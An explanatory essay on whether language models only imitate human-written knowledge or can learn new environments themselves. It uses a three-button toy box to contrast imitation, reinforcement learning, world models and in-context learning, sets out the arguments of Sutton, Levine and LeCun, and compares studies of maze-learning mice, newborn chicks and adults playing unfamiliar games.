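# Do language models only imitate human knowledge of the world, or can they learn new environments on their own?

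## What is the difference between imitating a world model and learning an environment?

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of a text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People wrote most of the training material, so the models can answer questions about chemistry or cooking without having done either. Researchers disagree about whether the models can also work out things that nobody wrote down. The computer scientist Richard Sutton said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* that these models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

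People on both sides use the technical terms loosely, so it helps to pin them down on one small machine. Imagine a metal box with a lamp on top, a slot in front and three unlabelled buttons in a row. Somebody built it yesterday and nobody has written a word about it. It works like this:

| Button | Lamp dark | Lamp lit |
|---|---|---|
| Left | lamp lights | lamp goes out |
| Middle | nothing | nothing |
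| Right | nothing | coin drops, lamp goes out |

The lamp is off at the start. The goal is to get coins, but nobody has told the learner the goal or the rules. This makes the box a novel environment, which is a setting whose rules and goals the learner has neither heard about nor trained on.

### Predicting the next piece of text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Training therefore fits

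$$P(\text{next text} \mid \text{earlier text})$$

The probabilities depend on the weights and the context. The weights are numbers inside the network, 32 billion of them in a mid-sized model. Training changes them, but using the model normally doesn't. The context is the text and other input available to the network as it produces its next output, including its own earlier output in the conversation.

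During training, an algorithm computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. The algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, or on what would happen to someone who acted on it.

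*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a language model's training, which few developers do. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. The model then trained on another 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, followed by long documents. The remaining stages were supervised finetuning on example responses (often called instruction tuning), preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, much of it on problems whose answers a program can check. For the 32-billion-weight model, everything up to the long documents took about 47 days and the rest took about 9.

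Commercial developers may divide training time differently. Anthropic (2026) describes the post-training of its autumn 2026 Claude models as "substantial" and lists synthetic data from other models among the training material. The description "trained on human text" is therefore approximate, and hardly any model that people use today was trained by text prediction alone.

### Copying a demonstrator

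Imitation learning means learning to reproduce what a demonstrator did in each situation. The situation is called a state, and what is done in it is called an action. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state or gives each action a probability. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, fits a policy to recorded state-action pairs.

Next-token prediction is the same calculation as behavior cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the writer as the demonstrator. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise describes both pretraining and supervised finetuning as mostly imitation learning. "Imitation" in this sense describes the training objective and doesn't settle what the trained network can do.

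Suppose a pure imitator were trained on film of an expert at the box pressing left, right, left, right. It would collect coins from its second press, faster than any explorer. If the builder then swapped the wires of the left and middle buttons, the imitator would keep pressing left when the lamp is dark, because the film never showed anyone doing anything else in that situation.

Without a film, the imitator can copy only what people do with other boxes. It might press the left button because people often start at the left, or press each in turn because characters in stories do that. What the buttons do affects its policy only to the extent that the people it copies changed course after similar results. This matters a great deal, because people who write about puzzles also write about solving them.

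A model that copies demonstrations can also compound its mistakes. One mistake can lead it into a state that the demonstrator never visited, where it has no example to follow and makes another. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* suggests that this problem comes from imperfect fitting, due to the data, the architecture or the optimisation, which better training could reduce. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suspected instead that it is a basic limit of next-token prediction.

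### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning means trying actions and making those that lead to reward more likely. The reward is a number received after each action, here 1 for a coin and 0 otherwise. The value of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from there on. With three presses left and good play, the value is 2 if the lamp is lit and 1 if it is dark. Lighting the lamp brings no immediate reward, so a learner that considered only immediate reward would have no reason to do it.

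A reinforcement learner that starts from nothing can keep six numbers, one for each button in each state of the lamp, all set to zero. It presses at random. On average it needs nine presses to get its first coin. After every press it corrects one number by a standard rule:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here Q(s,a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α sets the size of the correction and γ discounts later rewards. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the first coin raises the estimate for "right, when lit" from 0 to 0.5. The next time the learner happens to light the lamp, the estimate for "left, when dark" rises from 0 to 0.225, although that press earned no reward. Credit moves backwards from the coin to the presses that made it possible, and the learner settles into pressing left and then right,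 over and over.

If the builder swaps the wires, the learner's estimate for the left button falls, and it finds the middle one as long as it still tries other buttons occasionally. The learner has to balance exploring against repeating what already works, which a pure imitator never has to do.

Developers apply the same scheme to language models. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes the state as the question plus the text so far, the action as the next token, the policy as the model itself, and the reward as a score for the whole response. So the last stage of training is trial and error, but the developers pick the tasks, and the model stops learning this way when training ends.

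After training, an agent that learned by reinforcement learning can be just as unable to learn a new environment as one that learned by imitation. Psychologists use a toy box called a blicket detector, which lights up when certain objects are placed on it. In earlier tests that *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) recounts, agents trained by reinforcement learning mastered the arrangements they had practised on but failed on ones they hadn't seen in training. Agents trained to imitate, by behaviour cloning, failed in the same way.

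### Predicting what an action will do

The six numbers rank the buttons, but they contain no account of what the buttons do. A world model does. It is an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including what will follow from an action:

$$P(\text{next state} \mid \text{state}, \text{action})$$

The table of buttons and lamp states is a complete world model of the box. A methodical learner can fill in all six entries in seven presses and can then plan without pressing any more buttons.

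*OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives the same formula as one of three standard parts, along with a model of the reward and a model of what the learner observes in each state. What the learner observes can differ from the state. If someone tapes over the lamp, for example, the learner can't see the light and has to keep track of it from its own presses.

*World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) excludes systems that only generate plausible images of what comes next from its definition of a world model, because a robot needs predictions that depend on its own actions. A convincing video of a blinking lamp and falling coins would not help a robot choose which button to press.

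Outside robotics, people use the term "world model" more loosely. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, finds no agreed definition and borrows a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised answers. The next levels are a map, which shows a layout, and an orrery, a clockwork solar system that runs forward in time. The highest is a simulator, which can also handle changes that never occurred, such as a heavier sun. Two people who argue over whether a model "has a world model" may have different levels in mind.

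Pretraining predicts text, whereas a world model predicts states, and pretraining doesn't mark any part of the earlier text as an action. But the two kinds of prediction can overlap. If the earlier text is "The lamp was dark. She pressed the left button", a language model that gives a high probability to "and the lamp came on" is predicting the next state from a state and an action. Lab notes, recipes and bug reports contain many such passages.

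The two overlap most when the environment responds in text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained language models to predict the environment's next response, using more than 10 million records of agents working with terminals, search engines, apps and other tools. For example, given a description of a computer with almost no free disk space and a command to install a large package, the model should predict an error message. This training also made the models better at acting as agents on seven benchmarks. The result is good evidence that predicting text and predicting consequences can be the same task, but the training data recorded real actions and their results, which ordinary prose describes only sporadically.

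Written accounts often leave out what their writers take for granted. People who know the box press the right button only when the lamp is lit, but they needn't mention the lamp when they write about it. A text predictor trained on their reports would learn that the right button produces a coin, and would be wrong whenever the lamp is off. Writers also lie, joke and make things up, and a made-up story about the left button can serve as training text just as an accurate report can. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Mitchell quotes, calls text "a projection of the world". That seems fair, but a projection can lose the detail that an action depends on.

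*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) treats every language model as a world model in which the state is a string of tokens, the only action is to add a token, and the next state is the longer string. This is correct, and it settles the dispute by definition, but such a world model predicts only what the text looks like after the addition, not what happens to the things the text describes. Dubois grants that all the content lies in the policy, which chooses the next token, and looks for the interesting world model in the network's internal activity. The paper also suggests that developers start from text because there is so much more of it, roughly 10 trillion tokens compared with about a billion recorded examples of an observation, an action and the observation that followed.

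### Learning in the context and learning in the weights

A language model facing the box needs a harness, the software that passes it observations, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. When the model outputs "press middle", the harness presses the button and adds "nothing happened" to the context. In an idealised session, the model might then press right, and again nothing happens. It presses left and the lamp lights, then presses right, and a coin drops and the lamp goes out. Pressing right again does nothing. The model writes down a guess that the right button releases a coin only when the lamp is lit, and tests it by pressing left and then right. A second coin drops. The session takes seven presses to get two coins, while random pressing takes nine on average to get one. It covers only four of the six entries in the table, which leaves the model's account of the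 box incomplete but is enough to earn coins.

The head start comes from a prior, which is what a learner expects of a situation before experiencing it. Pretraining text has many descriptions of indicator lamps that show when a machine is ready, so a model expects the lamp on a box to do the same. If the lamp were a decoy, the model would waste presses because of that prior.

This kind of improvement, which comes from information in the context, is called in-context learning. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) contrasts it with learning in the weights, where training updates the network itself. The contrast is less sharp inside the computation. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning without training* that, for a simplified version of the standard network block, running with a context gives the same output as running without it on slightly altered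 weights. But the alteration is temporary. If the transcript is deleted, the model starts again from its first press, while the reinforcement learner still has its six numbers.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) ran a simpler version of this experiment in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly among buttons, typically five. The best button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button and never returned to it in more than 60% of runs. Only GPT-4 explored properly, and only when the prompt combined a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning and a summary of each button's average reward.

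*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on a game with four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time and the other three 50%, and the player had to identify the different one after 2 to 15 presses. People succeeded in about 61% of games, and the best models did about as well. Guessing would succeed in 25% of games and perfect play in 67.8%. The study also measured how well players chose which buttons to press separately from how well they drew conclusions from the results. When they reasoned at length, several models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse than people at choosing presses. Learning an environment requires both skills, so a test that provides the evidence measures only the ability to draw conclusions from it.

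These players knew what sort of puzzle they faced, which makes the tasks in both studies easier than the box. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) comes closer to it. Adults and six language models, including GPT-5, freely explored a detector to find which objects set it off and whether it took one object or a combination. The task is a blicket-detector experiment with the objects renamed "nexioms" so that knowledge of the published studies would help less, but its structure is still the same. The three-button box has a similar problem, because people have written plenty about lamps and switches, though nobody has written about this box. Both tasks are therefore only partly new.

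### Four questions in one

Whether language models only imitate or can also learn is four separate questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

- Does the model hold a world model? For the box, this means predicting what each button does in each state of the lamp, including combinations that no text describes.
- Where did it come from? A correct table could come from a manual, from trial and error during training, or from the model's own presses. The predictions would look identical.
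- Can it build a new one? Only a novel environment can test this, and the number of presses matters as well as the coins. Action efficiency is how few actions a learner needs to solve an environment, compared with people.
- Does it keep it? Continual learning is learning during use whose results last and build on one another. If somebody brings the box back next week, a model with unchanged weights starts again from its first press, unless the harness saved some notes and puts them back in the context.

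## Who says language models only copy people, and what is the argument?

Sutton is the best-known critic, but two other researchers have made related arguments. Sergey Levine works on robot learning at the University of California, Berkeley, and Yann LeCun won a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. All three think language models learn from people rather than from the world. They disagree about why that matters and what to build instead.

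### Sutton's argument

Sutton helped to invent reinforcement learning. In the September 2025 interview with Patel, who hosts a podcast, the points came up out of order, but they fit together roughly like this:

1. Language models only predict what a person would say, and it is the people who have the world model.
2. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a definition Sutton takes from the AI pioneer John McCarthy. Predicting the next token isn't a goal, because the prediction has no influence on which token comes.
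3. Without a goal, no output is better than another. A reinforcement learner can check its actions against reward, and a world model can check its predictions against events. A language model in conversation never finds out what it should have said.
4. Learning from experience means changing when something unexpected happens. Language models in use don't change.
5. Prior knowledge is a first guess at some truth. With no truth to check against, what language models get from people isn't prior knowledge of anything.

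Sutton concludes that human text is the wrong place to start and that AI should learn from its own experience throughout, as he says squirrels and infants do.

The fifth step matters most in practice, because someone could accept the other four and still train a model on text first and by trial and error afterwards, which is what developers do. Sutton also has a historical reason for rejecting that plan. *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton's 2019 essay, argued that methods which rely on human knowledge keep losing to those that make better use of growing computing power. Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge needn't be harmful in principle, but that researchers get locked into it, and admitted he was speculating about why.

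Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, restates the case as a point about efficiency. Most of the computing power used for a language model goes to running it, and it learns nothing while it runs. Training takes the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. Even the reinforcement learning uses tasks that people designed.

Sutton also cites what he calls the big world hypothesis. A new employee becomes useful by learning what the clients want and how the company works, and nobody could have put all of that into a training set beforehand. This is probably the most persuasive part of Sutton's case, since it doesn't depend on what anyone means by "goal" or "truth". But it is an argument for learning on the job, which a system could still do after training on a lot of text.

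### Levine's cave

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Levine (2025) tries to explain why next-token prediction on text has produced much more capable systems than video prediction. Video shows the physical world far more directly than text does, so a model that predicts video might be expected to learn how the world works, much as people do from experience. Levine argues that language models copied some of the mental representations people had already formed, without needing the learning algorithm people used to form them. The title compares language models to the prisoners in Plato's allegory, who see only shadows on a cave wall and take them for reality, with human writing as the shadows.

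In part of the essay, Levine warns against inferring from the success of language models that brains learn in a similar way. The inference is tempting because scientists trust simple theories that predict a lot, such as Hooke's law, which says that the force of a spring is proportional to how far it is stretched. Next-token prediction is also simple, and it produces abilities that look like those of a mind. But Levine argues that the training could instead be "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". Similarly, a photocopier can produce correct proofs by a simple process without explaining how mathematicians work.

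Unlike Sutton, Levine can accept that language models know a good deal about the world, as long as they got that knowledge second-hand. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) takes a similar position and treats this second-hand knowledge as the reason for the models' success. People themselves use a highly compressed version of the physical world, and text conveys that version. It remains open whether copying the products of human learning also copies the ability to learn. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that it does.

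### LeCun's version

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun gives a more technical explanation of why video proved harder than text. He points out that a vocabulary is finite, so a network can give every possible next word a probability. It can't do that for every possible next frame of a video, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10<sup>24,082</sup> possible versions. Most of the detail also can't be predicted from earlier frames, so training a network to get every pixel right is wasted effort.

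LeCun's remedy is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the input into a shorter description that leaves out unpredictable detail, and a second network predicts the next description. If someone pushes a full bottle, the system should predict that it may fall over, but not where each drop of water will go. However, the encoder can make prediction perfect but useless by giving every input the same description.

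This explanation competes with Levine's, although both could be partly right. If a video model trained by LeCun's method, with no human text, came to reason as well as a language model, that would suggest that the earlier video models had the wrong training objective. If it learned a lot of physics but still reasoned poorly, Levine's account would seem more plausible.

LeCun also argues that a system with a world model can plan by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a desired state, even in situations it has never encountered, whereas a "pure" language model only produces one token after another. His other complaint is about rare cases. Developers can hire experts to write example answers to common questions, but he says they can't cover all the unusual ones, so a system that seems brilliant can still fail at something basic.

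LeCun and Sutton disagree strongly about the value of a head start. LeCun hopes for a general encoder that developers would pretrain on large amounts of data and then adapt to a particular experiment. He says pretraining should give it a good starting position. Much of that learning would come from observation, without actions or rewards. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) argues for combining learning from observation with learning from action. Observation works well with large amounts of data but has trouble separating causes from correlations, while action can find new solutions but often takes a huge number of attempts. The paper proposes a third component to decide when to use each, which engineers now decide by hand. It is as blunt as Sutton in saying that current models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed.

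### Claims that depend on a definition

Patel suggested in the interview that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that predicting tokens doesn't influence them. This is reasonable, and it rules out pretraining as a source of goals, but it doesn't obviously rule out later training. Developers reward models for writing programs that pass tests, and such a model can run its code and rewrite it if it fails. Patel gave the example of models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said mathematics is different because a proof needs only computation, whereas people and machines have to learn from observation how the physical world behaves.

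That concession shifts the argument from goals to the kinds of environment in which models can learn. By McCarthy's definition, a system that gets tests to pass under varied conditions has some ability to achieve a goal. Experimenters can measure that ability without deciding whether the goal is really the system's own.

"Ground truth" raises a similar problem. The text that a model trains on is the truth about what somebody wrote, though not about the world. Patel uses this in the later essay to argue that imitation is just reinforcement learning over a very short period, in which each episode lasts for one token. The mathematics supports this up to a point. Suppose the model draws a guess *a* from its probabilities π, and gets a reward *r* of 1 if it matches the actual next token *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The standard reinforcement-learning update, averaged over possible guesses, is

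$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big] = \pi(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(x)$$

where ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights. The pretraining update is ∇ log π(x), which points in the same direction. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.25, the reinforcement-learning update is a quarter of the size. So the two kinds of learning are closer than Sutton's contrast suggests. But the next piece of the training text stays the same whatever the model guesses. The learner never sees its own action change anything, and that was Sutton's complaint in the first place.

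Patel also says that whether a language model has a "world model" or only a model of people is a semantic question, and objects to defining "world model" by how a system acquired its knowledge. This objection seems right as a point about the term. LeCun's remarks about "pure" language models have a related weakness, because they apply to fewer and fewer systems. LeCun accepts that a system is searching when it generates many candidate answers and picks the best one, but considers this a primitive kind of search. How well such a system plans is then a matter of degree.

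### Claims that a test could settle

Sutton's claim that language models can't predict what will happen can be tested by giving a model a situation and an action, asking for the result, and checking its answer. The main theoretical reason to expect some success is that text depends on whatever produced it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) credits this argument to Jacob Andreas and illustrates it with the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17. A predictor can store these numbers one by one, but it is more efficient to represent them as the primes up to 17. Similarly, the most efficient way to predict many documents may be to represent the hidden causes behind them.

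*The Cave Allegory Revisited* makes the point with a blind oracle in a deeper cave, who hears the prisoners talking and tries to predict their next syllable. The oracle can't see even the shadows, but it would predict better if it worked out what the prisoners were talking about.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, however, lists the writers' grammar, beliefs and intentions as the hidden causes. These are very close to what Levine says the models copy, and they include the writers' mistakes. Facts about the world become useful to a predictor when many people write about the same thing, because the facts explain why their accounts agree. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect language models to learn how kitchens, chess or common software work, but little reason to expect them to learn how a box that nobody has described works.

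*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives a different reply, that critics confuse the task that shaped a system with what the system does inside. Human brains also learn by predicting what comes next, and they use general knowledge about tigers to predict where one will jump. This counters the claim that a next-token predictor *must* be shallow. It doesn't answer Sutton or Levine, who object that a language model learns about tigers from sentences, while a brain can learn by seeing them.

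LeCun's position is harder to test, at least in one form. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM* (2026) reports an interview in which LeCun says that a language model can state what an action might lead to, but only by reproducing patterns in its training text. In the article's example, many models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away, although the car has to be there. Such mistakes support LeCun's claim, but correct answers can't refute it, because the claim is about how the model reaches its answers. To test it, researchers would need to look inside the network or ask about situations that no text covers.

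Sutton insisted in the interview that language models "will not be surprised by what happens next". Models do change course within a context, so the claim is false if it covers that behaviour. Patel's example was a model that tries one approach to a mathematics problem, notices that it doesn't work and starts again. Anyone can check this by giving a model an unexpected result and watching its next action. But the model's weights normally stay the same, so the claim is largely true if surprise has to change them. Patel grants that this is a serious gap and suggests giving models a tool to finetune themselves on what they have observed. Researchers had told him that simply training a model on everything it observes doesn't work well.

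The claim about priors can also be tested, by giving a pretrained network and an untrained one the same environment and seeing which learns faster. The result does not depend on whether Sutton would call the pretrained network's advantage "knowledge". Patel argues that reinforcement learning could not have produced the Olympiad results or working software without pretraining, because an untrained network would never have got started. The arithmetic supports this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random choices would produce a particular 20-token answer once in 10<sup>100</sup> attempts, and reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen until an attempt succeeds.

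Learning from human data can help a system at first but still limit how good it becomes, and Sutton has a good example of this. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned first from human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned only from playing itself, and became stronger. Patel accepts this, but notes that AlphaGo was already better than any person, so the human games hadn't held it back much. Borrowing an analogy from Ilya Sutskever, he compares human data to fossil fuels, which a civilisation can need for a while and later replace.

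AlphaZero's results may also not carry over to the real world. It could play a huge number of games because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, describes the big world hypothesis as the view that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. If so, a learner in the real world can't practise as easily as AlphaZero did, and a head start helps it more.

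### What the critics have said since

Sutton has started a company, Oak Lab. In the Sequoia podcast, Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the view that language models are not a useful starting point, unless Sutton means that a different system would have to learn that quarter again. Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake".

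*图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports a talk in Shanghai in July 2026 in which Sutton criticised the current fashion for world models that simulate low-level physics. He thinks a world model should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?", and that the learner should discover three-dimensional space and the laws of physics rather than have designers build them in. He acknowledged that nobody can yet build the full system he has in mind, and that general AI might take 5, 10 or 20 years. In an interview from the same day, published in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), Sutton said he was disappointed by eight years of concentration on human data, but saw the arrival of AI agents as a turn back towards learning from experience.

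In another essay, *Sporks of AGI*, Levine applies a similar idea to robots. He argues that simulations and videos of people can supplement a robot's own experience but can't replace it. Levine joked that readers who found the article obvious were split about evenly over whether it was obviously right or obviously wrong.

LeCun still criticizes language models, but he gives them a larger role than the headlines suggest. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that they do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He contrasted this with driving, which a teenager can learn in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. At the end of November, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported his view that training on written data alone will never produce human-level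 intelligence. That view leaves open what a system could do if it started with text and then learned by acting.

The system LeCun describes in the 鉅亨網 interview would still include a language model to handle conversation, stored knowledge, code and mathematics. A separate world model would predict the results of actions, and a third part would choose actions that meet the system's objectives and safety limits. LeCun also predicted in the interview that the need for a new paradigm will be obvious to everyone by early 2027, although the solution may not exist by then.

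## Do animals and children really learn new environments without prior training?

Sutton's example of a real learner is a squirrel, and LeCun's is a teenager who learns to drive with little practice. If such learners start from almost nothing, a language model's enormous training looks like a poor substitute for the ability to learn. The comparison is less damaging to the models if these learners start with substantial knowledge or abilities.

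### Mice in a dark maze

Some of the best measurements come from mice. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a cage to a maze of dark tunnels and left each mouse alone for seven hours. Each path into the maze forks six times, which makes 63 junctions and 64 dead ends in total. One dead end had a water port that released a drop when a mouse poked it. The mice had never been in a maze before, and all ten thirsty mice found the water within about 33 minutes.

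The shortest way to the water passes six junctions, and each one offers three options, counting turning back. Knowing the route therefore takes

$$6 \times \log_2 3 \approx 9.5 \text{ bits}$$

of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. After about ten drinks, the mice made just over a third as many wrong turns as at first. Late in the night about three-quarters of their trips to the water were perfect. The researchers also turned the whole maze by 180 degrees, and three of the four mice they tested still went to the water first, so they can't have depended on a scent trail.

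Ten other mice had water at home and found none in the maze, but they still spent 44% of their time in the maze. The psychologist Edward Tolman argued from experiments with rats that animals can learn a lot from such unrewarded exploration. In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and a third found none until the eleventh day. The third group's errors then dropped almost at once to the level of the rats that had always found food. Tolman concluded that these rats had already learned the layout but had no reason to use it before the food appeared, which psychologists call latent learning. The rats that never found food also improved a little, so getting out of the maze may have been a small reward.

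Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, found something similar in a three-dimensional labyrinth. Untrained mice solved a complex route within a few rewards, and computer modelling of their behaviour suggests that they had learned much of the layout before the first reward. The mice seem to build a world model by moving around, with no examples to copy, which is close to what the critics say language models lack. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus, the brain regions usually thought to be responsible for rapid learning, could do the same, although they explored less efficiently.

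Some mazes take longer to learn. The 14 mice in *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance* took between 3 and 18 days to settle on the best route through a maze with several routes and barriers. Those that explored most at the start tended to settle soonest. Some experimenters do train their animals first. The mice in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* learned how the cue and the reward worked in a small maze before they went into a larger one.

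### What mice bring to a maze

Wild mice live in tunnels, and the mice in the labyrinth seemed already prepared for such an environment. Rosenberg and colleagues found that they rarely turned back at a junction and tended to alternate left and right turns. A simulated mouse with only a few such habits explored about 87% as efficiently as the real mice, compared with 60% for one that turned at random. The 19 mice that explored the labyrinth had nearly the same habits, which the researchers suspect are innate.

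The same habits may explain part of the study's most surprising result. On their first trip, nearly all the mice made the final stretch from a dead end deep in the maze to the exit without a wrong turn. Rosenberg and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the mice learned the way home in a single visit. But if a mouse turns round only at dead ends, its final stretch without a wrong turn will always start at one, whether or not it knows the way. The mice's trips to the water are better evidence of learning, because the water could have been at any of the 64 dead ends and no walking habit would lead them to the right one.

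Mice are also slow to learn tasks that don't resemble anything in their natural lives. In one common laboratory task, a mouse has to turn a small steering wheel to the right when a light appears on the left. This rule is one bit of information, but mice need about 10,000 trials over three to six weeks to learn it, and they never get especially good at it. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that the mice in the maze learned about 6,000 times as much per hour. That figure may exaggerate the difference, because a bored mouse at the wheel can explore only by giving wrong answers. Still, the two results together make it hard to conclude that mice can learn any new environment quickly.

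Animals inherit some preferences about what to do. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice learned the layout of a new arena by wandering around it before anything had threatened them. When a threat came, they tended to take the shortest route to shelter, a preference they didn't have to learn.

### How much a genome can hold

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that this kind of preparation explains most of what animals do. He points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. On this account, animals are competent early because they are born with brains wired to learn certain things quickly, not because they have a clever learning algorithm that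 computer scientists have yet to discover.

The genome can't specify that wiring connection by connection, however. The human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> connections, and it takes about 37 bits to pick out one neuron from 10<sup>11</sup>. The genome has about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> letters of two bits each. The shortfall is

$$\frac{10^{14} \times 37}{3 \times 10^{9} \times 2} \approx 600{,}000$$

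Even if the whole genome were a wiring diagram, it would be hundreds of thousands of times too small to specify every connection in the brain, so it has to contain rules for growing a brain instead. A worm with 302 neurons is simple enough for its genome to specify every connection. Zador gives the example of place cells, neurons that become active when an animal is in a particular spot. Rat pups form them the first time they explore outside the nest, which suggests that they are born with the tendency to make maps but have to learn each one.

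A mid-sized pretrained language model starts with 32 billion weights, which take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the genome holds less than one gigabyte. Zador suggests that the genome's small size could be an advantage, since it has room only for fairly general rules. A follow-up, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, likewise argues that the limit favours simple circuits that an animal can reuse and adapt when its environment changes.

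### Newborn chicks and neural networks

Researchers need to control everything an animal sees from birth to separate what it inherits from what it learns. Chicks suit this well because they can walk on their first day and don't need their parents. Justin Wood's laboratory raises them in chambers where the only object they see is on a screen. According to *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021), chicks raised with a single object, seen from a limited range of angles, can recognise it from new ones. Machine-learning systems typically need thousands to millions of labelled images to learn to recognise objects, so brains appear to need far less data.

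*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) tested that assumption by giving networks the same visual input as the chicks. The researchers built virtual copies of the chambers in a video-game engine and recorded what an animal moving around in them would see. They trained vision transformers, image networks with the same basic design as language models, on the recordings. The networks learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had.

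Some of the chicks' apparent advantage therefore came from how people had counted the data. A chick that sees one object for days gets a huge number of slightly different views of it, in an order that shows which views belong together. This weakens the claim that brains must have a better learning algorithm, at least for recognising objects. The result doesn't extend to exploration, because the researchers' software decided where the virtual animal went.

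### Adults in an unfamiliar game

Adults who learn a new game in a minute or two have years of experience to draw on. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this experience helps by making different parts of it unusable. They built a game in which a player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They told players to finish quickly but didn't tell them the goal. They then made versions that looked or responded differently but had the same structure and shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version.

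| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks that hide which things are objects | 7.7 |
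| All of the visual clues about objects removed | 20 |

Players of the last version died 40 times on average, compared with about 3 times in the original, and moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. The researchers also made a harder version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and found it extremely difficult themselves, even though they had played the earlier game hundreds of times.

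The most general expectations mattered most. Knowing that keys open doors helped players, but expecting that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike helped them more. Infants also acquire the general expectations first. On a smaller game, a reinforcement-learning program took about 4 million actions whether or not the pictures were familiar, while people took about 3,000 with familiar pictures and about 6,500 with unfamiliar ones.

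Prior knowledge may not explain the whole gap. At that rate of play, 20 minutes is about 60,000 actions, still far fewer than the program needed for an easier game. But the players knew that things fall and that games have goals, and the program was a 2018 design, so it's unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from a better way of learning. The people in *Language and Experience* (2025) learned ten other new games about as quickly, and the median participant solved nine of them within ten lives. A program built to form explicit theories of how each game works solved all ten. Programs can evidently learn this quickly too, although they may need well-chosen starting assumptions.

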